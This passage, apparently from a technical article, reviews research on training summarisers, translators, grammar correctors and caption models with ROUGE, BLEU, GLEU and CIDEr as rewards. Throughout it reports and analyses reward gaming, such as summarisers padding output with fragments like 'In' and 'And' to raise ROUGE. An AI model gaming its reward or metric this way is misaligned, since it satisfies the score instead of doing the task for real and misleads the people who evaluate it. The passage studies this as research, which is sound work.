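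All three versions use the same network. The imitation version learned only from the references. The reward-only version started from the imitation version's parameters and continued with self-critical training, which compares the ROUGE-L score of a sampled summary, used as the reward, with that of the generator's greedy summary. The mixed version started from the same parameters but kept some imitation alongside the reward.

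The human evaluation used 100 randomly chosen test articles. Raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw each article next to the reference and generated summaries, without knowing which was which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and separately for relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

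| | Imitation only | Reward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 38.30 | 41.16 | 39.87 |
| ROUGE-2 | 14.81 | 15.75 | 15.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 35.49 | 39.08 | 36.90 |
| Readability (of 10) | 6.76 | 4.18 | 7.04 |
| Relevance (of 10) | 7.14 | 6.32 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points but lowered readability by 2.6. Relevance fell by only 0.8, so the summaries still covered a good part of the right material. ROUGE-2 was not the reward, but it would have made a poor held-out metric because it also rose by almost a point. Anyone who had looked only at ROUGE would have chosen the reward-only version. The paper's abstract does not distinguish between the two versions. It reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model" and, in the next sentence, better summaries in human evaluation, but the reward-only version got that score and the mixed version got the better ratings.

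Paulus and colleagues also trained on New York Times articles and their accompanying abstracts. The reward-only version reached 43.27 on ROUGE-L, the mixed version 43.10 and the imitation version 40.41, so adding imitation to the reward lowered the score by only 0.17 points. Nobody rated these summaries, so it isn't known whether the reward-only version's were as hard to read as those it wrote for CNN and Daily Mail articles.

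### The Formula One example

One article in the paper is about the racing driver Jenson Button, whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix, which would have been his 100th race for McLaren. All three summaries open with this fact. The imitation summary scores 41.58 on ROUGE-1, the mixed summary 44.00 and the reward-only summary 50.00.

The reward-only summary begins with a complete and accurate sentence but later turns into fragments. "Lewis Hamilton has", "In 11 races" and "To lead 2,000 laps" each appear near the end, punctuated as sentences, and the last two sentences are "In" and "And". According to Paulus and colleagues, short, truncated sentences towards the end were the most common readability problem in the reward-only summaries.

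The other two summaries read better but are also unreliable. The mixed one calls Button a team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the eleven races in the article are those since a collision between Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg. The imitation summary places Button in Azerbaijan, where, according to the reference, Formula One had yet to race. The raters scored readability and relevance but not accuracy, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that a summary is true.

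### Why fragments pay

Paulus and colleagues do not explain why a generator trained on ROUGE should end in fragments. The derivation that follows is not in their paper, but it needs only the formula for the F-score. With $m$ matches, a candidate of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words, the score is $F = 2m/(c+r)$. Suppose the generator adds $k$ more words, of which $h$ match. The new score is

$$F' = \frac{2(m+h)}{c+r+k}$$

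Multiplying out shows that $F'$ is greater than $F$ exactly when

$$\frac{h}{k} > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F}{2}$$

Adding words to a summary raises its ROUGE F-score whenever the share of added words that match the reference is more than half the current F-score. At an F-score of 0.40, it is enough for more than one in five of them to match.

A 30-word summary with 15 words that match a 40-word reference has an F-score of 30/70 = 0.429. If the generator adds five words and four of them match, the score rises to 38/75 = 0.507. If two match, it still rises, to 0.453. The score falls only if one or none of them match, and with one match it drops only slightly, to 0.427.

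The F-score discourages padding only slightly. When a summary is exactly as long as its reference, its F-score equals its precision, so extra words raise the score if they match the reference more than half as often as the words already there. The new words don't have to form a sentence. Adding a common word such as "in" or "and" will probably raise the score, unless the summary already contains that word as often as the reference is likely to.

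The Formula One summary fits this account. Six fragments, fourteen words in total, follow its last long sentence. A hand count of single words, treating "races" and "race" as the same word, gives five matches: "Lewis", "Hamilton", "in", "races" and the final "and". That is 36%, above the 25% threshold that applies at a score of 0.50, so the fragments raised the score even though most of their words matched nothing. The generator has no access to the reference when it writes, so adding fragments will sometimes lower the score, but training favours the habit if it raises the score on average over many articles.

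The reward in the experiment was ROUGE-L, which counts only matches in the right order. The inequality still holds, with $h$ as the number of words the addition adds to the shared sequence, but the condition is harder to meet. Some ROUGE programs compare texts sentence by sentence, so order matters only within a sentence. Each full stop then lets the words after it match regardless of the words before it, which may be one reason why the reward-only summary contains so many full stops.

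The researchers also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, which produced summaries that almost always reached the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence. The inequality is consistent with this. At a ROUGE-2 score of 0.16, adding a word raises the expected score if the pair it forms with the previous word has more than an 8% chance of matching. But matching pairs are rarer than matching words, so the formula alone doesn't explain why ROUGE-2 lengthened the summaries more than ROUGE-L did.

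### Mixing imitation back in

The mixed version minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, much as Google's researchers had done for translation:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = 0.9984\, L_{\text{reward}} + 0.0016\, L_{\text{imitation}}$$

Paulus and colleagues describe the weight as a correction for the different magnitudes of the two losses, so the small weight on imitation does not necessarily make its effect negligible. The imitation loss counts the log-probability of every reference word in full, while the reward loss multiplies the log-probability of each sampled word by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is usually small.

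Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the sampled summary beats the greedy one by 0.05. After weighting, the multiplier is 0.05 for each sampled word and 0.0016 for each reference word, so the reward term still counts about thirty times as much as the imitation term in that update. But its direction depends on the sampled summary, so much of its effect cancels out over many updates, while the imitation term always pushes towards the human-written summary.

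The researchers expected imitation to help because the imitation loss in effect trains a language model, which captures readability better than a count of shared words. Imitation probably also helps because human-written summaries stop after a complete sentence, so training on them makes the model more likely to stop there and less likely to add another "In" or "And".

The mixed version kept 1.4 of the 3.6 ROUGE-L points that the reward-only version had gained, and its readability rating was 7.04, compared with 4.18 for the reward-only version. Its ratings were also slightly higher than the imitation version's, by 0.28 for readability and 0.31 for relevance. The paper gives no error bars for any of these figures, and these two small differences between averages over 100 articles could be due to chance. The reward-only version's drop in readability from the imitation version is about nine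 times as large, so chance is a much less likely explanation for it.

Two other features of the experiment limit what one can conclude from it. All three versions belong to one family of networks. The software also prevented them from using the same three-word sequence twice in a test summary, because the researchers had noticed that reference summaries almost never do. The ratings therefore don't show how repetitive each version would have been without this ban. The ban could also have caused some of the broken sentences, because the software has to choose another word whenever the most probable one would complete a repeated sequence.

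Grammar is less of a problem if the generator selects whole sentences from the article. *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes such a system. Its reward includes a weighted sum of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, because training on a single variant might not improve the others. A grammatical sentence can still follow badly from the one before it, so the reward also includes a coherence score from a separate model.

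### Rewards based on questions

In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) repeated the ROUGE experiment with a different network. They wanted a reward that depends less on exact wording, and reasoned that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article.

Software makes each question by removing a name from a sentence. A second neural network, trained to answer questions about a text, then predicts the missing name from the summary. One score measures the overlap between the network's answer and the correct one. The other, called confidence, is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. If the sentences come from the article, nobody has to write a reference summary.

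A summary in fragments should score badly, because the question-answering network was trained on ordinary prose and has trouble finding answers in anything else. But the score can miss other errors. If the missing word in "the council approved the new bridge on ___" is "monday", a summary that says the council rejected the bridge on Monday still supplies the right answer.

To compare the metrics, Scialom and colleagues used the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected for the three versions of their model. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. The confidence score on questions from the article had higher but still low correlations, 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance.

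Low agreement on individual summaries is a particular problem for a training reward. ROUGE scores added up over many articles can rank whole summarisation systems reliably, but *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) reports that ROUGE can hardly distinguish good summaries of the same article from mediocre or bad ones. Self-critical training compares a sampled and a greedy summary of one article at every step, so ROUGE may be a poor guide for its updates.

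Scialom and colleagues trained one version of their summariser with ROUGE-L as the reward and others with a combination of ROUGE-L and the two question scores. One combination weighted all three equally, and another took its weights from a regression fitted to half of the older human ratings: 0.86 for ROUGE-L, 2.27 for confidence and 0.64 for answer overlap. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 test articles that did not appear in the older ratings.

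| | ROUGE-L | Answer overlap | Answer confidence | Readability (of 10) | Relevance (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Reward: equal weights | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Reward: fitted weights | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written references | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

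With ROUGE-L as the reward, readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14, a larger drop than in the 2017 experiment. Relevance again fell only a little. The summaries often started sensibly but became meaningless as they went on. This time the decline also showed up in automatic metrics, as both question scores fell and ROUGE-2 dropped from 17.78 to 16.30.

The versions trained on the combined rewards gained less on ROUGE-L but had higher relevance than the starting model. With the fitted weights, readability did not differ significantly from the starting model's. With equal weights, which give ROUGE-L relatively more weight, readability was a point lower, and Scialom and colleagues attribute the drop to ROUGE-L.

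The mixing weight weakens the comparison between the rewards. Scialom and colleagues say that they used a mixed objective for every version trained on a reward, and that they set the weight on the reward to 0.5 for the combined rewards. They take this as a sign that a better metric needs less imitation to keep the text readable. But their formula has the same form as the one from 2017, so a weight of 0.5 gives imitation about 600 times as much influence relative to the reward as 0.9984 did. They do not give the weight for the version trained on ROUGE-L. If it was 0.9984, the extra imitation could explain some of the difference in readability between that version and the others.

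Whatever the mixing weight was, this result casts doubt on mixing in imitation as a general solution. In 2017, a small share of imitation was enough to restore readability, but here a version that its developers also describe as mixed was almost unreadable.

### ROUGE as a reward for pretrained models

The summarisers of 2017 and 2019 were trained only on news articles and their summaries. Later generators start from language models pretrained on very large amounts of text, so they write fluently before reinforcement learning begins. A KL penalty can then keep their outputs close to those of the initial model.

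*RewardsOfSum* (2021), which proposes new ways to select the summaries used in fine-tuning, notes that a ROUGE reward does not easily improve performance. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) report a more favourable result in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They trained T5, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Separate runs used different metrics as the reward, including ROUGE, and all of them applied a KL penalty.

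Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that this task is not easy to game. Models given reinforcement learning after ordinary training did better than models given ordinary training alone, both on automatic metrics and with human raters. These results are averages over the different rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of ROUGE. They also don't show what would have happened to the summaries without the KL penalty. The researchers did test removing the penalty on another task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The reward rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but the text became less natural, as measured by a separate language model.

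By 2025 a newer training method, GRPO, had become common. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each output's reward as a baseline, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because of this division, even small differences in ROUGE can produce sizeable updates.

In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with ROUGE-L as the reward to train two small Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models were trained to answer open-ended questions and instructions, not to summarise. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also scored answers to 150 prompts for the 3-billion-parameter model, without knowing which model had written them.

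| | 1.5 billion, before | 1.5 billion, after | 3 billion, before | 3 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mark from GPT-4 | 3.21 | 2.62 | 3.59 | 3.37 |
| Answers with a mark of 4 or 5 from GPT-4 | 39% | 9% | 53% | 41% |
| Mean mark from people | – | – | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Repeated word pairs | – | – | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| Words per answer | – | – | 194 | 182 |

The smaller model's GPT-4 scores clearly fell. The evidence for the larger model is mixed, because its GPT-4 scores fell slightly and repetition nearly doubled, but its human scores did not fall. The answers tended to be generic. For instance, when asked to sort some AI technologies into categories, the model would define each one instead. These are real faults, but they are much less severe than summaries that trail off into single words.

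Gaming may not be the main cause of the lower ratings. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak to teach the models much. The references were also uneven in quality, since some were casual replies from Reddit. Direct imitation of the same references lowered ratings far more. GPT-4's rating of the 3-billion-parameter model fell to 2.59, and the human raters' fell to 1.93. A generator that moves towards weak references can get worse even if the metric measures the resemblance perfectly.

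Better references seem to change the outcome. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train language models to follow instructions, mostly with BLEU as the reward. In one run, they used the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L, with 1,000 prompts and five references for each, most of them written by strong language models. This raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without prior chat training from 34.3 to 41.6 on four benchmarks graded by another language model. Using BLEU alone with the same five references raised it to 44.2.

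Graders of this kind have their own biases, so the human check matters. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a model trained on BLEU and one from a model trained with a reward model. One researcher judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other researcher did so in 52.5%. The test was small, the judges had a stake in the result, and it did not cover the run that included ROUGE-L. But it showed no sign of the collapse that human raters found in 2017 and 2019.

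The success depended on the references. When Chang and colleagues took them all from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark average was 34.6, almost the same as with no training. Those references averaged about 670 tokens (words or parts of words), but the generator could write at most 512 during training, so for many prompts it could not match the reference's length.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward other than ROUGE, combining an F-score for topics with a separate length score. A KL penalty again limits how far the generator can move from its reference model. The separate length score lets developers set the penalty for extra words directly, whereas under ROUGE that penalty depends on how well the summary already scores.

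## Translation models trained on BLEU

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe training a neural successor to Google Translate's statistical system on a reward closely related to BLEU. The training raised the system's BLEU score, but people fluent in both languages did not rate its translations any higher.

### A reward for single sentences

When BLEU scores a single sentence, even a good translation can get zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. If the reference is "the council approved the new bridge on monday", the translation "on monday the council approved a new bridge" scores zero, the same as gibberish, although seven of its eight words match. If every sampled translation of a sentence scores zero, the policy gradient can't favor the better ones.

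Wu and colleagues therefore used a substitute that they called GLEU. It pools all the runs of one, two, three and four words instead of computing a separate precision for each length. With $m$ for the number of matching n-grams, $c$ for the number in the output and $r$ for the number in the reference, GLEU is the smaller of precision and recall:

$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{m}{c}, \frac{m}{r}\right) = \frac{m}{\max(c, r)}$$

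The score ranges from 0 to 1, and the researchers report that it correlates quite well with BLEU over a whole test set. The reference sentence above has 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26 n-grams.

| Output | Matching n-grams | All n-grams | BLEU | Google's GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the council approved the bridge on monday | 16 | 22 | 0.515 | 0.615 |
| the council rejected the new bridge on monday | 17 | 26 | 0.595 | 0.654 |
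| on monday the council approved a new bridge | 12 | 26 | 0 | 0.462 |

GLEU gives the third sentence a usable score, but like BLEU it puts the false sentence first.

GLEU gives a generator less incentive to pad its output than ROUGE does, although Wu and colleagues don't discuss this. Once an output is as long as its reference, extra words raise GLEU only if the share of new n-grams that match is higher than the current score. For the ROUGE F-score, that share only has to be higher than half the current score. Each extra word also creates four new n-grams, and a word that doesn't fit the words before it can match only one of them. If the generator adds "approved" to the end of the false sentence, ROUGE-1 rises from 0.875 to 0.941, but GLEU falls from 0.654 to 0.600. The trailing fragments that raised ROUGE in summaries would therefore usually lower GLEU.

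The training had two stages. Wu and colleagues first trained each model on references until it stopped improving, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English–French. They then continued with reinforcement learning for about three more days. For each source sentence, the software estimated the average reward from 15 sampled translations and subtracted it as a baseline. To keep the training stable, the researchers mixed in some imitation. Their objective, which training maximises, was

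$$O_{\text{mixed}} = O_{\text{reward}} + 0.017\, O_{\text{imitation}}$$

The weight on imitation relative to the reward is about ten times what Paulus and colleagues later used for summaries. But the two rewards differ in size and in how they are sampled, so we can't infer from this ratio how much more strongly imitation constrained the translation model.

### Higher BLEU, unchanged ratings

The researchers trained on 36 million sentence pairs for English–French and 5 million for English–German. They tested single models and ensembles, which combine the predictions of eight models. Single-model scores are averages over eight training runs.

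| BLEU on test data | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–French, ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–German, ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 |

For English–German, the single models gained about 0.4 points on the development data but lost slightly on the test data. Wu and colleagues used the development score to decide when to stop training, so part of that gain may be ordinary overfitting to the development sentences.

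Part of the French gain was also available without reinforcement learning. Beam search tends to select short translations, because every additional word lowers the probability of the whole. Wu and colleagues adjusted the search to compensate for length and to penalise translations that leave parts of the source sentence untranslated. On the English–French development data, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with plain beam search, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with the best search settings for each model. The researchers' explanation is that the model had already learned from the reward to translate the whole sentence, since omissions and additions both lower GLEU. On this account, about half of the gain came from more complete translation, a real improvement that the two search adjustments could largely supply.

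For the human test, raters compared four French translations of each of 500 English sentences and scored each translation from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A score of 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might contain some grammar mistakes.

| | BLEU | Mean rating (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
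| Neural ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the ratings didn't improve. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small. The gain of 0.81 BLEU points may have been too small for raters to notice. Or BLEU may not match translation quality as people perceive it.

The test can't separate these explanations. The first neural ensemble scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher than the statistical system. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points would add about 0.14 rating points. The paper doesn't give the spread of the ratings, so it's unclear whether 500 sentences are enough to detect a difference of that size. The rate is also doubtful, because BLEU can overstate or understate the gap between systems of different types.

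Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score without improving the translations, which raters liked just as much as before. The text did not become unreadable, as it did in the summaries trained on ROUGE alone. Google's raters judged only the French ensembles. Nobody rated the German translations or those of a single model, where any flaws might have been easier to see.

Google's researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data because it may have improved only the BLEU score and not the translations. There, the neural system, trained by imitation alone, still beat Google's statistical production system in all six translation directions. For English to French, its mean rating was 5.30, compared with 4.93 for the statistical system and 5.50 for human translators.

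Gains remained small when researchers moved to Transformers, the type of network that replaced Google's 2016 design. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used a version of BLEU as the reward on three translation tasks. Training on the reward alone added 0.2 to 0.4 points. Of the mixtures of reward and imitation they tried, the best gave imitation a weight of 0.3 and the reward 0.7. This mixture raised Chinese–English BLEU from 24.29 to 25.04. Adding text in only one of the two languages to the ordinary training data, without any reinforcement learning, raised the score further, to 26.13. The study has no human ratings, so it can't settle the question raised by Google's test.

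### Did the reward teach the model anything?

The reward may not even be the cause of such small gains. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this with a German–English Transformer in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Reinforcement learning with a BLEU reward raised the model's test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

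A constant reward produces an average update of zero, by the same identity that makes it safe to subtract a baseline. But training takes one sample at a time, and each update raises the probability of whatever the generator happened to sample.

In the earlier example, the generator gives "rejected" a probability of 0.5, "approved" 0.4 and "debated" 0.1 after "the council". Suppose the reward is always 1, there is no baseline, and the step size is 1 to make the effect visible. If the generator samples "rejected", the update raises that word's probability to 0.70. If it samples "approved", that word rises to 0.65. The three probabilities become more equal only if it samples "debated", which happens one time in ten. The highest of the three probabilities is 0.50 before the update and 0.65 on average after it. On average, the update therefore concentrates probability on one word, even though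 the constant reward gives no information about which word is right.

Choshen and colleagues found that training on BLEU made the model concentrate its probability on fewer words, which they call the peakiness effect. Average entropy, which is lower when probability is more concentrated, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. They suspect that this concentration, and not the content of the reward, accounts for at least part of the BLEU gain. How concentration raises BLEU is less clear. If training sharpened every prediction by the same rule, the most probable word at each step would stay the same, so greedy decoding, which always picks that word, would produce the same output. Beam search could still choose a different sentence, because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences.

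They also tested how far the reward could move a word up the probability ranking, using a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 words and word pieces. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words earned 1, and all others earned nothing. When the correct word started in second place, training moved it to the top. When it started third or fourth, 100,000 steps were not enough, even with a far larger step size than translation models normally use. This is because a generator can only learn from words it samples, and it mostly samples words that are already probable.

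Before reinforcement learning, the actual translation model already ranked the reference's next word first in about two thirds of cases. In about half of the remaining cases, it ranked that word fourth or lower, where the simulation suggests that training would have little effect on it. After reinforcement learning, more reference words ranked first and fewer ranked second, but the other ranks in the top ten showed little consistent change.

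Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed these conclusions. They trained German–English models on a collection of translated talks, starting either from a model already trained on that collection or from one trained on a different collection, which had to adapt to a new domain. They also tried versions of the method that Choshen and colleagues had not emphasised, such as subtracting a running average of past rewards. Another version, minimum risk training, draws five translations of each sentence and shifts probability from the worse ones to the better ones. The table gives BLEU scores with beam search.

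| | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training with BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on the new references | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward did not reproduce the gains. With the usual learning rate it lowered the scores during training in the new domain, and with a smaller rate it added only 0.09 points on average. Yet it concentrated the model's probabilities more than any version of the BLEU reward did. The average probability of the most likely word rose by 115%, compared with 89% for the plain BLEU reward. If concentration were enough to raise BLEU, the constant reward should have done best.

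Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that low-ranked words could move up the ranking if the generator sampled unlikely words more often. Negative rewards, such as those produced by subtracting a baseline, helped too.

The two papers' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. In the same-domain condition, the plain BLEU reward added only 0.12 points, which fits the earlier finding that a model has little to gain from data it has already learned from. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that this may explain why the constant reward did surprisingly well. But in a new domain, where the model still has much to learn, the content of the reward clearly matters.

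A constant reward also can't explain Google's gain. The Google researchers subtracted the average reward of their samples from each sample's reward, so if every sample earned the same reward, the difference would always be zero and the reward part of the objective would have no effect on training. Their French model must have learned something from GLEU, unless the continued imitation accounts for the gain. The dispute doesn't address whether what the model learned made the translations better, because both sides judge the results by BLEU.

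### How weak optimisation can limit gaming

To learn to game a metric, a generator must first sample a bad translation that scores well, and training must then reinforce it many times. If reinforcement learning mainly swaps a model's first and second choices, as Choshen and colleagues found, the model will rarely sample anything as strange as a row of unfinished sentences. This weakness kept the BLEU gains small, but it may also have kept the translations from getting worse.

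The sizes of the gains fit this explanation. Google's best single-model result raised BLEU by 2.5% of its starting value, while the hard-to-read summaries of 2017 had gained about 10% on ROUGE-L. A source sentence also restricts a translation much more than an article restricts its summary, so a well-trained translation model has fewer plausible alternatives to sample.

There are other possible explanations, such as the penalty for padding in Google's GLEU or the share of imitation in the objective. No experiment here varies the strength of the optimisation and also collects human ratings. The new-domain models would have been a good test, since minimum risk training raised their BLEU scores by 6.7 points, but the main results don't include human ratings. Google's result is therefore weak evidence that BLEU is safe as a reward. A stronger training method, or a generator that samples more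 widely, could exploit faults in BLEU that the 2016 system never reached. The same caution applies to learned metrics used in place of BLEU.

### Grammar correction

People did prefer the output of a reward-trained model in grammar correction, a task closely related to translation. The model corrects sentences written by people learning English. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 720,000 pairs of original and corrected sentences, using a metric called GLEU as the reward.

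Despite its name, this is not Google's metric. It resembles BLEU but also takes the learner's original sentence into account. With $H$ for the output, $R$ for the reference, $S$ for the original and $N$ for the number of n-grams that the listed texts share, the precision for each n-gram length is

$$p'_n = \frac{N(H,R) - [\,N(H,S) - N(H,S,R)\,]}{N(H)}$$

The part in square brackets counts n-grams that the output kept from the original but that aren't in the reference. These are probably errors that the program should have corrected. The metric then combines the precisions with BLEU's brevity penalty.

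Suppose a learner writes "the council approve the new bridge in monday" and the reference is "the council approved the new bridge on monday". If the program corrects only "approve", seven of its eight words match the reference. The eighth, "in", is an error left over from the original, so the metric subtracts one from the match count, and the single-word precision is 6/8 = 0.75. An uncorrected error therefore lowers the score twice, because it fails to match and also incurs a deduction.

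The formula could also, in principle, reward a generator for replacing penalized words with other wrong words. If the program changes "in" to "at", the sentence is still wrong, but the deduction disappears and the precision rises to 0.875.

The human evaluation gave no sign that this had happened on a large scale. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained one version by imitation alone and another by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. For 200 sentences from the development data and 200 from the test data, online workers ranked the outputs of both versions and four older systems, along with human corrections and the unedited originals. A rating program turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

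| | GLEU, development | Human score, development | GLEU, test | Human score, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 38.21 | −1.072 | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| Imitation only | 48.24 | −0.052 | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| With reinforcement learning | 49.82 | 0.169 | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human corrections | 55.26 | 1.769 | 62.37 | 1.565 |

The version trained on the reward came first among the six systems in all four columns. On the test data, its lead over the imitation version was about a tenth of the gap between the original sentences and the human corrections. The gain is modest, and the paper gives no error bars, but the lead appears on both sets of sentences.

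The choice of metric may explain why the outcome differed from Google's. In earlier research, native speakers had preferred this GLEU to other grammar-correction metrics, and it deducts for uncorrected errors, which matter to readers. The task also leaves little room for strange output, since a good correction copies most of the original. The reward-trained model still made errors, such as changing "Fish firming" to "Fish shops", which is fluent but, as the researchers note, changes the meaning too much.

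### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

BLEU produced much larger gains in the 2025 instruction-following experiments of Chang and colleagues. Before training on it, they measured its agreement with human preferences on 889 prompts for which users of a public chatbot comparison site had chosen the better of two answers. With five references per prompt, all written by language models, BLEU gave the higher score to the user's choice in 74.2% of cases. Two strong reward models did so in 76.7% and 77.6%. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user in 65.1% of cases, about nine percentage points below BLEU. With one reference from a very small language model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%.

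For their main experiment, the researchers trained on 5,000 prompts with one reference each. They drew the prompts from a collection in which humans had written roughly half the references. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, judged by another language model, for two sizes of Qwen2.5 without prior chat training.

| | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 |
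| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 |
| Score of a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as the BLEU version | 45.8 | 37.7 |

The random reward addresses the doubt that Choshen and colleagues had raised about translation. It raised the larger model's score by one point and lowered the smaller model's by four, so here the content of the reward clearly caused the improvement. But the last row weakens the case for BLEU, because imitation with as many training steps scored slightly higher than the BLEU reward on the larger model and nearly four points higher on the smaller one. On a third model, from the Llama family, the two methods scored almost the same. Chang and colleagues add that no comparison between the methods is entirely fair, because they work so differently.

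The researchers credit their success to stronger language models, better references and better training algorithms. The starting point probably matters just as much. Google's model had already learned all it could from its references by imitation before reinforcement learning began. The Qwen models had not yet learned to follow instructions reliably, and the BLEU reward gave them their first training on these references. A smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts supports this explanation. Training the larger model on prompts where its first answers had the lowest BLEU scores raised the benchmark average to 45.3. Training it on prompts where it already scored well gave an average of 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. This resembles Kiegeland and Kreutzer's finding that a BLEU reward helps a translation model most in a new domain.

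The human evaluations also made different comparisons. Google's raters compared the same system before and after reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues' two judges compared the BLEU-trained model only with one trained on a reward model, so their test does not measure how much people would have preferred it to the model before that training. On a held-out check of factual accuracy, the BLEU-trained model's answers scored higher than those of both the reward-model and the imitation versions on two of three question sets.

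The larger BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the smaller one 52%. The word can't have added much to the reward, since it occurs in fewer than 1% of the references. Models trained with the reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think that the training amplified a slight preference already present in Qwen. If so, the habit is related to the peakiness effect and isn't gaming.

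## Caption models trained on CIDEr

Caption generators write a sentence about a photograph, and since 2016 researchers have often trained them on a metric called CIDEr. Its designers expected programs to game it and built defences into a version called CIDEr-D. Generators trained on CIDEr-D still learned to end captions with fragments such as "with a", and researchers had to change the score again to prevent this.

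### How CIDEr works

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about the same image. People describe a picture in many ways, so CIDEr compares the caption with several human ones. It also gives rarer n-grams more weight, because a phrase like "on a" fits almost any picture.

Let $h_k(s)$ be the number of times n-gram $k$ occurs in sentence $s$, $|I|$ the number of images in the dataset, and $d_k$ the number of images with at least one reference that contains $k$. The weight of the n-gram in that sentence is

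$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \cdot \log\frac{|I|}{d_k}$$

In a dataset of 1,000 images, the logarithm is 0.11 for an n-gram that appears in the references of 900 images and 4.6 for one that appears in the references of 10.

For each n-gram length, the weights of a sentence form a vector. CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between the caption's vector and a reference's vector, which is 1 if they contain the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. It then averages over the $m$ references $s_1, \dots, s_m$:

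$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert\, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

The final score is the mean for n-grams of one to four words.

To test CIDEr, Vedantam and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two captions was more similar to a human-written one. With 48 references per photograph, CIDEr agreed with the workers on 84% of pairs. When programs had written both captions, it agreed on 72%, compared with 68% for METEOR and 64% for BLEU. As in BLEU's early test, none of these programs had been trained on the metric being tested.

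### The defences in CIDEr-D

Vedantam and colleagues made three changes in CIDEr-D to guard against gaming.

The original CIDEr metric reduces words to their stems, so "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all count as "fish", and a caption with the wrong form gets full credit. CIDEr-D drops stemming, so only the right form matches.

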